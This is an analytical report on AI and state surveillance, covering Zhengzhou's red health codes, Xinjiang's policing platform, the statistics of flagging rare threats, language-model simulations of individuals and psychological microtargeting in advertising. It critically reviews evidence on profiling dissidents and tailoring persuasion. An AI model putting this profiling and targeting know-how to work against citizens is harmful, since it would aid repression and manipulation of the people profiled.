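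The city's party discipline office later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Chen's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that only 446 of them had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside Henan and had scanned Zhengzhou site codes that other people had shared. Being a depositor and scanning a Zhengzhou code was apparently enough to trigger a red code, whether the person was standing in the station or testing a shared code at home.

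This crudeness helped to expose it, because depositors had a common grievance and compared experiences on social media. They pointed out that they had come from places with little covid. Local staff blamed errors in the database, and the city's hotline denied that the city had issued the red codes, according to Global Times, a state newspaper. Neither answer explained why the codes had turned red for people who banked in Henan but had never left their home provinces.

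On 22 June, about a week after the first press reports, the discipline office announced penalties for five officials. Two senior members of the city's covid command had made the decision. One, a deputy head of the party committee that oversees the police and courts, lost his party and government posts. The other, the head of the city's Communist Youth League, received a serious warning and a demotion. The three who had carried out the order received lesser penalties. Zhang (2022) reported in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* that a national health official then insisted the codes were for epidemic control only.

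Within three weeks some depositors' codes were turning red again. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), many turned green as soon as the depositor phoned the city hotline, which made people more suspicious. On 10 July a large crowd of depositors still protested in Zhengzhou, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them. The next day the authorities promised to start repaying customers with smaller deposits. The red codes had kept some people away and gained the city a few weeks, but it eventually resorted to violence and repayments.

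### What the officials did not need to know

The officials in Zhengzhou in effect steered depositors' actions without reading or changing their beliefs. They hardly needed to model what each depositor believed, because everyone on the list had lost access to their savings, and a scan at the station was a good enough sign that a person had come to complain. They did not predict which depositors would lead a protest and which would give up and go home, and everybody got the same red screen instead of a tailored message. They could target people this way because the protest was about a bank, which has a list of its customers. A government facing a protest over censorship would have no such list to start from.

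A local social credit score would not be much help in judging a person's loyalty. In Meritown, 300 hours of volunteering earned 50 points and abusing a family member lost 50, so a person who did both had the same score as someone who did neither. Public servants there had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn them only by volunteering. A loyal official and a cynical one would therefore earn the same points, leaving the dictator's information problem unsolved.

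The red codes gave officials a partly new ability to restrict people's movement. With a list of names, police could have stopped 446 people at the stations and on the streets of one city, and Chinese local governments have long sent staff to intercept petitioners. Restricting hundreds more in other provinces, some as far away as Liaoning in the north-east, would have been much harder without the app. But the codes worked this way only while everybody had to scan them several times a day. That requirement largely disappeared in December 2022 with the end of zero-covid, which Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret as a sign of miscalibrated control.

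Brussee doubts that Beijing wants a comprehensive score. He argues that most citizens are well behaved, and that it is far more efficient to suppress selected dissidents with the covert tools the state already has. This argument rests partly on cost, so it weakens as software makes it cheaper to analyse everyone. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, warned in October 2026 that AI could turn the ratings from a way of managing risk into a means of watching behaviour, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). Lin also found that the system was still fragmented among agencies and local governments.

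China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a proposal from outside the social credit system to predict what individuals will do. It is an August 2025 patent from Guizhou Normal University for using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents". The inputs would include reports of a person's personality traits, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent does not explain how to collect the data on cultural influences. It is also only a proposal, whereas the policing platform in Xinjiang was already flagging people.

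## Xinjiang: predicting who is a threat

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In late 2016 the authorities there began a campaign of mass detention, and according to credible estimates they held up to one million people in "political education" camps. A police computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), helped officials decide whom to investigate and detain. It combined records on the whole population and sent officers the names of people it classed as suspicious.

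Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The researchers could not log in or reach the central servers, so the app shows what officers had to record and do, but not everything the central system did with the data.

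### What the platform collected and flagged

Cameras, checkpoints and petrol stations recorded where people went. Equipment at some checkpoints also secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones. The platform drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials entered other details, including a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious status, during home visits, street checks and interviews in the camps. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government bodies and state companies to visit families regularly and watch them.

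The platform usually flagged people because their records departed from what the authorities considered normal. They might have used more electricity than usual, driven a car registered to somebody else, let their phone drop off the network or stayed abroad "too long". The authorities also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks people use to get round censorship. Some warning signs were religious, such as preaching the Quran without permission, but most were not. People could also come under suspicion because a relative had a new phone number.

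Each flag produced a task for a local officer. In a case of unusual electricity use, the officer saw the dates and the meter reading, questioned the resident and picked a reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then recorded whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint system detected someone on a watch list, officers received instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

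The authorities restricted some people's movements instead of detaining them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after the police released him from a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him they updated the list every day, and agreed that he should stay at home.

Many of the platform's rules were simple if-then rules, such as an instruction to investigate any driver who was not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more sophisticated methods. On this evidence, the platform monitored people on an enormous scale and collected some feedback through the officers' forms, but it did not build a full model of each citizen. The app did not estimate what a person believed, or whether they would respond better to a favour than to a threat.

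### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners published leaked documents from the Xinjiang authorities, including four short bulletins on the daily use of the platform. James Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating classified Chinese documents, called the documents "very authentic".

Some of the bulletins contain the results of simple searches that a clerk could have run on an ordinary database. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), from the same office, lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and then applied for Chinese visas.

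*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the results of one week's flags in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Between 19 and 25 June 2017 the platform notified local governments of 24,412 suspicious people, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
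| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The figures do not quite add up. The totals for the four prefectures come to 24,612, which is 200 more than the overall total, and the outcomes come to 23,993, which leaves 419 people unaccounted for. These discrepancies may be clerical or translation errors, and they are too small to change the overall pattern. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports the same overall total and outcomes, and concludes that the authorities considered almost everyone flagged worthy of detention.

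Without the people officials could not detain and the 419 who are unaccounted for, 18,485 remain. Officials locked up 16,389 of them, or 89 per cent. The officers' investigations could in principle have caught the platform's mistakes, but they cleared hardly anyone, even if all 419 went free.

Errors in the records did not clear people of suspicion. Local officials had reported that some people on their lists had moved away, and that others had phones registered in another name or were using a dead person's documents. The regional command replied that people who were difficult to check were "risks within risks" and ordered a search for them. It also told officials to base each person's treatment on the number and seriousness of the tags against them. Public officials could avoid this treatment by clearing matters up with their employer and signing a guarantee.

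### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a state that tries to predict who will become a threat will inevitably make many mistakes. Any such system needs a threshold for deciding that someone is risky, and lowering it catches more real opponents but also flags more people who are not threats (false positives). The two researchers call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they argue that better AI can shift the problem but never remove it.

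The problem is worst when the base rate is low, meaning that very few people in the population are real threats. Suppose that a system scans one million people, that one in 10,000 is a threat, and that the system correctly identifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of non-threats. It will flag 99 of the 100 real threats. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will be real threats.

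The police can then ignore most of the alerts, which makes the system useless, or investigate them all and anger thousands of innocent people. If an analyst has to check every alert, the state loses the speed that made automation attractive. The predictions also get worse as people adapt to surveillance.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think this makes governments lurch between tightening and loosening control, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is zero-covid, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak. Local officials enforced it rigidly for nearly three years, and the health codes sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began, while the police pursued some of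 the protesters.

Zero-covid is hard to read as a test of political prediction, though. The codes were designed to find infection, not disloyalty, and a lockdown confined everyone in a building whatever colour their codes were. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain, which could have ended the policy without any protests. The episode is better evidence that a burden shared by a whole city gives strangers a common cause, much as the red codes did for the bank depositors in Zhengzhou.

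### When a regime can live with false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is too strong, because the result depends heavily on how accurate the system is and on whom the regime is looking for. For a population of one million:

| Share of people who are targets | Accuracy | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
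|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 99% | 198,000 | 8,000 | 96% |

Probably no one could predict rebellion with 99.99 per cent accuracy. The last row is easier to imagine, at least as a goal, because it describes a search for discontented people rather than dangerous ones. Almost all the flags would be correct, but the list would have 206,000 names, and most of those people would probably never act on their discontent.

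In Xinjiang the authorities accepted a huge number of false positives. Official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". If one in 10,000 of the roughly ten million people in the four prefectures was a real threat, there were about 1,000 threats. Even if officials had caught all of them in that single week of June, 94 per cent of the people they locked up that week would have been harmless. The true rate is unknown, but it would have to be far higher for most of the detentions to have been correct.

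The campaign continued anyway. Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims make up only about 1 per cent of China's population, so the state could surround them with police, and most other citizens had little chance to learn what was happening. But the campaign took a great deal of labour. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red from working so hard to keep up with the work the platform generated. China could not easily treat all 1.4 billion of its people in the same way.

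Mistakes also do the regime less harm if it does something milder than sending people to camps. In the original example there are 101 false flags for every correct one, so acting on the flags is worthwhile if each mistake harms the regime less than about a hundredth as much as a correct flag helps it. A wrongful arrest probably does more harm than that, since it takes up a cell and turns a family against the government. A polite phone call or an automated message could easily do less. Even home visits would be practical, since having two officers spend two hours with each of the 10,098 people flagged would take about 20 officers working for a year.

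Venezuela used mild punishments on a large scale under Hugo Chávez. Xu describes how in 2004 the government identified several million voters who had tried to remove Chávez from office and circulated the list throughout the bureaucracy. Those voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. They had already revealed their views, so the government did not have to predict who opposed it, but the case suggests that a regime can penalise millions of people without imprisoning them.

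However, a mild intervention is less likely to stop a determined organiser, so the regime gains less from each person it flags correctly. People who are warned also learn that the state is watching them personally. In Guo and Kostka's experiment, learning this lowered approval of surveillance.

The dilemma still limits what even a ruthless regime can learn. A man in a camp cannot show that he would have remained peaceful, so officials never find out if they were wrong about him. If they count every detention as a success, the system will appear accurate however bad it is, and they will have no record of false positives to use in improving it. The opponents it missed will also remain unknown until they act. A long list of people with unusual records therefore does little to solve the dictator's information problem.

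### Whether surveillance reduces unrest

Mass detention may prevent protests even if the police choose the detainees badly, so it is hard to tell from Xinjiang whether surveillance technology works. China as a whole provides better evidence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of police contracts for facial recognition, and found that local police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

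Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. Conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a protest takes place, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and they do not depend on what the police have bought. The researchers tested whether weather that normally goes with more unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

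A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases of facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras made no difference without facial recognition, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The last result makes it less likely that the finding just reflects better-run local governments. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

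The estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is only marginally significant. The weather is random, but police forces chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those that bought more may have improved in other ways too. The main analysis also excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is weak evidence about the IJOP. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

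The study's findings are compatible with the calibration dilemma, because facial recognition picks out people whose pictures the police already have. The technology might also work by frightening people into staying at home, which would not require the police to predict anything. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Xu's work on the Golden Shield Project also suggests that surveillance is useful against people the police already know. A local official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Xu found an increase in political prisoners in counties with the new street cameras. The increase remains when Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing are left out, so the harsh repression in those regions does not fully explain it.

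Xu also provides evidence that repression replaced co-optation, instead of just taking money from it. In counties that had completed the first stage of the project, the shortfall in spending on welfare and other public services was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security. If the police had only taken money from other departments, the two amounts should have been about the same. Xu could not rule out that officials had started giving benefits to selected individuals, which would be closer to tailored control, but the rise in arrests suggests that they relied more on punishment.

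The evidence on co-optation is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Xu uses farm output as one measure of government support for farmers, and finds that grain production fell by about 5 per cent in the counties with street cameras, relative to other counties. Production may instead have fallen because those counties were losing farmland to growing towns.

### Language models in police work

The version of the IJOP app that Human Rights Watch studied dates from 2017, before language models were capable enough to help with such work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that Chinese police have since begun testing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers on the spot. Most of these projects are pilots. Cheung and Lau say the police mainly use DeepSeek for drafting documents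 and other basic tasks, and that local police work still depends heavily on manpower. The book they cite for this came out in 2024, before DeepSeek's models had spread through the public sector, so their account of police use may rest on thin evidence.

*The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of Chinese models.

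Patents suggest what Chinese institutions would like to build. China Media Project describes a system from a university in Chongqing for judging the risk posed by petitioners. It would use cameras and sound sensors to detect strong emotions when citizens meet officials. It would also class people as high-risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had been without steady work for over a year, or had reportedly not left home for a week. These criteria are as crude as many of the IJOP's, and many harmless people would meet at least one.

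The Fujian Police Academy has proposed a system that would detect crowds before they turned into protests, using cameras, sound sensors and official reports. If it missed an incident, it would review the recordings to improve its detection. This is a more promising use of machine learning than predicting disloyalty, because a crowd eventually becomes visible, so the police can find out what the system missed. China Media Project does not know whether the authorities will fully deploy any of these inventions.

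Companies are also selling the police tools that supposedly detect what people think and feel. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera may well be able to estimate someone's pulse, but the police cannot tell from a fast pulse whether the person is a dissident or just afraid of them.

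A Russian project shows that such systems can fail before anyone can test their predictions. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the FSB, Russia's security service, commissioned a system called Pauk, or "spider", to analyse the news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests, but the contractor could not produce a stable service. China has far more money and expertise, but Mei (2026) warns in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* that its push to integrate AI into internal security might create new vulnerabilities.

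Language models could make the biggest difference to the work that exhausted Xinjiang's officials. A model could phone everyone with an unusual electricity bill, ask why it was unusual, and compare the answer with other records. This would remove much of the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect when people have to check every alert. But the model could only judge whether an explanation was plausible, and the police would still have no reliable record of who had been a threat.

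## How well a model can predict one person

Researchers who work with volunteers can measure how often their predictions are wrong, which the police in Xinjiang cannot do. They can build a model of someone, ask the model and the person the same new question, and compare the answers. These tests give the best available estimate of how accurate a model of an individual citizen could be.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to predict. Group averages, such as the share of a town that opposes a new tax, are the easiest. Predicting what one named resident would say about the tax is harder, because a model can get the share right without correctly identifying who opposes the tax. Predicting what that resident will do about the tax next year is usually harder still.

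### Group averages

Language models can often predict how a population will respond on average. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on national samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer as a representative range of Americans would, and compared the effects in its answers with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. (A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are no guide to the results, and 1 means that the two line up perfectly.)

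*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and predicts how groups will answer survey questions without using interviews or individual records. On new questions from surveys similar to those in its training data, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match a group's real answers. Assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole gives an error of 5.6 per cent, so the system is a modest improvement.

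Predictions are riskier on unfamiliar questions. The survey firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents, compared simulated Americans' answers with real polls. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A ruler who has made people afraid to answer honestly would mostly be asking questions for which no good polls exist.

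### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

The best-known attempt to simulate named individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later.

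The researchers gave a language model what each person had said and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. They removed questions that the interview had more or less asked already. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives these results:

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Share correct |
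|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so even an excellent model would get many answers wrong. For this reason, the researchers originally divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency, which gave the widely quoted figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is not the share of answers the model got right.

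Dividing by consistency is reasonable, but it makes weak predictions look strong. Predicting the most common answer for everybody would score 75 per cent on this scale (an accuracy of 59.3 divided by a consistency of 79.5) without distinguishing between any two people. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that accuracy and that consistency the model closes. It closes half of the gap with the interview alone and two thirds with the interview and survey together.

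That is a lot of information about individuals, and much of it came from fairly little talk. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. An older machine-learning method did about as well as the best-informed simulation, at 72.6 per cent, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, whereas the language model could predict answers to questions that nobody in the study had answered. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

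### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, using that person's earlier answers. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built the main public dataset for making digital twins, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), from just over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects.

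*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of the same people, with 164 outcomes on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. The digital twins scored 74.8 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent means an exact match. The same model scored 73.4 per cent with no information about the person, and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for a model given demographic facts alone.

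This correlation measures whether the twins rank people correctly on a given question, which is what a regime would need to pick out its opponents. It was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins also tended to be less accurate for people further from the political centre.

One possible explanation for the twins' errors is that people answer partly at random, which no model could predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this with 49 questions that participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61 per cent of the variation between people was stable, but the language model explained only about 5 per cent. Most of the variation it missed was therefore stable rather than random. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language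 model's personalised predictions. Switching to newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not help.

Politics was a partial exception. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable differences in how people answered particular questions, compared with almost none on 29 questions about other things. This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that twins do worse on politics, but the choice of questions may explain the difference.

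These results probably differ from Park's largely because of how closely the model's information related to the questions. Park and colleagues found that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The twins often had to predict opinions from personality tests on unrelated subjects. If this explanation is right, a small, relevant file can be more useful than a huge one. For example, one candid conversation about the government might reveal more about a person's loyalty than ten years of shopping receipts.

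Most of this evidence is also American, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four language models on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. When the models had to give a single answer for each person, they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple lookup of how people with the same demographic traits usually answer.

### What a correlation means for a list of names

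Suppose that a regime wants to find the tenth of a city's adults who are most hostile to it, and a model gives every adult a hostility score. If scores and actual hostility both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

actual hostility = *r* × score + √(1 − *r*²) × *e*,

where *r* is the correlation and *e* stands for everything the model misses. With a correlation of 0.2, people with a very high score of 2 are on average only 0.4 above the mean. If the regime flags the tenth of adults with the highest scores, then out of every 100 people it flags:

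| Correlation | Really in the most hostile tenth | Less hostile than the average adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 10 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 39 | 10 |

In a city with a million adults, the regime would flag 100,000. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be wrong about 83,000 of them and miss 83,000 of the people it was looking for. With a correlation of 0.6, both numbers would fall to 61,000.

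The digital twins achieved a correlation of 0.2 on new questions. The higher figure in the table is close to the 0.64 that Park and colleagues' best simulation reached on survey questions with ordered answers, and to the 0.61 that Ahn and colleagues found between people's own answers four weeks apart. So a regime that had asked everyone directly a month earlier, and had got honest replies, would make a list about as good as the one in the bottom row.

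Smaller groups are harder to identify because their base rate is lower, which also makes rare threats hard to predict. If the regime wanted to find only the most hostile 1%, about 3 of every 100 people it flagged would be in that group with a correlation of 0.2, and about 19 with a correlation of 0.6.

### From answers to actions

A person's stated opinions may be of little help in predicting what they do. In Park and colleagues' study, participants decided how much real money to share with or entrust to other people. The best-informed simulation missed their choices by an average of 29 per cent of the scale. Assuming that everyone made the average choice gave an error of 28 per cent, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 21 per cent. Interviewing participants for two hours improved predictions of what they said about politics and religion, but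 not of their decisions about money.

Predictions several years ahead have a longer record of poor results. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which ended in 2017, hundreds of researchers used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The data came from thousands of families and included interviews with parents, teachers and the children. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

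Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same data to predict 484 outcomes, in case the six outcomes were an unlucky selection. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. For the median outcome, the best method explained 3 per cent of the variation between families, a correlation of about 0.17. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the best method did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other, most of which change slowly or follow a regular course.

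Models trained on bigger datasets can predict some outcomes better. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) presents life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, such as jobs, moves and illnesses, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Its training data covered six million Danes, according to *LifeSentence* (2026), which describes a successor that needs data on only about 65,000 people. Life2vec predicted deaths and some personality traits more accurately than earlier methods did on the same data. But Denmark's registers record every death, so the researchers could train and check the model on a known outcome, while a regime trying to predict disloyalty would have no such record.

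Cantrell and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large set of government records, mainly because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children. A regime could similarly ask people whether they planned to protest, but fear would make their answers unreliable.

Over very short periods, a detailed record of behaviour is more useful. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people. They trained a separate model on each person's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. Each model used the person's last 16 actions to predict the next eight, which covered roughly two minutes of phone use. About 17 per cent of the predictions broadly matched what the person did, rising to 26 per cent when the model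 was most confident. This is impressive when someone could do thousands of different things next, but much of phone use is habit. A model predicting whether someone will join a demonstration for the first time has no such history to learn from.

### Political views from everyday traces

If a regime can work out people's politics from other things they write or do, it does not have to ask them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats using Reddit users' comments from non-political forums. The model scored 0.80 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On Debate.org, where users had stated their party, it scored about 0.69. Discussions of religion, economics and science revealed more than discussions of sport or music. *Predicting Political Ideology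 from Digital Footprints* (Kitchner, Anantharama and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of around 91,000 Reddit users, also found that activity in non-political forums could predict ideology very accurately.

But the Reddit users in the newer study were unusually easy to predict. Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular in a forum for conservatives or a forum for Democrats, so everyone in the test was a committed partisan of one of two parties. Prediction worked much less well for a broader group. In *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) compared more than 19 million website visits by 1,003 people in Germany with their survey answers. They concluded that the potential to extract sensitive political information from browsing remains limited, and that surveys measure attitudes more reliably. People's writing may reveal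 more than their browsing, but the German participants were also not selected for being partisan.

A dictatorship would find the Reddit method hard to copy, since it has no popular forum where thousands of people openly say they oppose the government. It could instead train a model on dissidents it had already caught. But those people were caught because they spoke up or made mistakes, so the model might learn to recognise outspoken or careless opponents and miss the quiet ones.

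### How a regime's position differs

A state could have far more data than any of these researchers, and could have it for the whole population. Cantrell and colleagues note that larger samples can improve predictions, with diminishing returns. The interview results suggest that private conversations would be the most valuable data, because they are the most likely to touch on the question the regime cares about. A state that could read them might predict people considerably better than the digital twins did.

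A regime would have difficulty finding out whether its model predicted people's beliefs accurately. The American participants were volunteers with little reason to fear answering honestly, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's answer. Where people misrepresent their views, a model could score very well on that test and still be wrong about what they believe. Repression can also deprive a model of useful data, as Yang found with automated censorship. Anonymous surveys would give the regime more honest averages, but it couldn't use them to check its predictions about individuals.

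The best substitute would be messages that people believe to be private, like the letters the Stasi opened. Protests would be a poor test because they are rare, and because whether someone joins depends partly on what other people do that day, which no personal file contains.

None of these studies tested whether a model can identify hidden political beliefs among people who fear punishment for them, or predict which individuals will join a protest. There is also little evidence on how well a model can predict one person's responses to different messages or pressures, which a regime would need to know to tailor its methods. Park and colleagues' simulations ranked the average effects of five experiments well, but even the best version exaggerated their size by a median factor of 4.9. Individual responses are harder to check than averages, because nobody can observe how a person who received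 a warning would have reacted to a job offer instead. A regime would have to try each approach on different people and assume they were alike.

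## Psychological microtargeting in advertising and campaigns

Advertisers and political campaigns have spent years trying to work out which messages suit which people. They use microtargeting, which means sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on data about them. Psychological microtargeting uses data about personality. For example, a travel company might advertise the same island to outgoing people as a place to party and to shy people as a place to rest. Researchers have tested such messages on millions of people, mostly with advertisements that people only read or watch.

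### Facebook likes and Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a person's Facebook likes could predict many personal traits with high accuracy, as Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) recount in *LLM-Generated Ads*. A model is trained on data from people who have shared both their likes and their answers to a personality test. It learns which likes go with which traits, and can then estimate other people's personalities from their likes. A later study, cited by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that a model given 300 of a person's likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did.

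Cambridge Analytica, the trading name of a group of companies called SCL, promised to use such estimates to win votes. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at changing people's votes by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company got Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose quiz app had about 300,000 users. Because the app also collected data on users' Facebook friends, it gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's own company matched about 30 million of them to American voters by name, date of birth and location, and sold the resulting profiles to SCL.

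Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), investigated SCL for three years and found its operation fairly ordinary. SCL had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. One of the largest files held about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, while the psychological file held ten on each of 30 million. SCL built its models mostly with free, widely used software. The models had some success predicting the traits of people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees also doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

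SCL used its scores to find clusters of similar people who might receive the same advertisement, rather than to write a separate message for each voter. The ICO suspected that some of the data informed advertising in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not establish which data any campaign had used. It found no evidence that the company took part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. Simchon and colleagues say that the company most likely exaggerated its early claims and that its influence is difficult to establish.

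### The Facebook advertising experiments

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that psychological targeting works. Its three advertising campaigns reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes. For example, people who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and those who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

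The largest campaign sold beauty products to women. The researchers wrote one set of ads for extraverts and another for introverts, and showed both sets to both audiences. Women who saw ads that matched their personality made 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with 9.8 for mismatched ads, a difference of 54 per cent. Matching made no difference to clicks. A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness to experience, or how much they prefer novelty to the familiar. Matched ads produced about 30 per cent more installs and nearly 40 per cent more clicks than mismatched ones.

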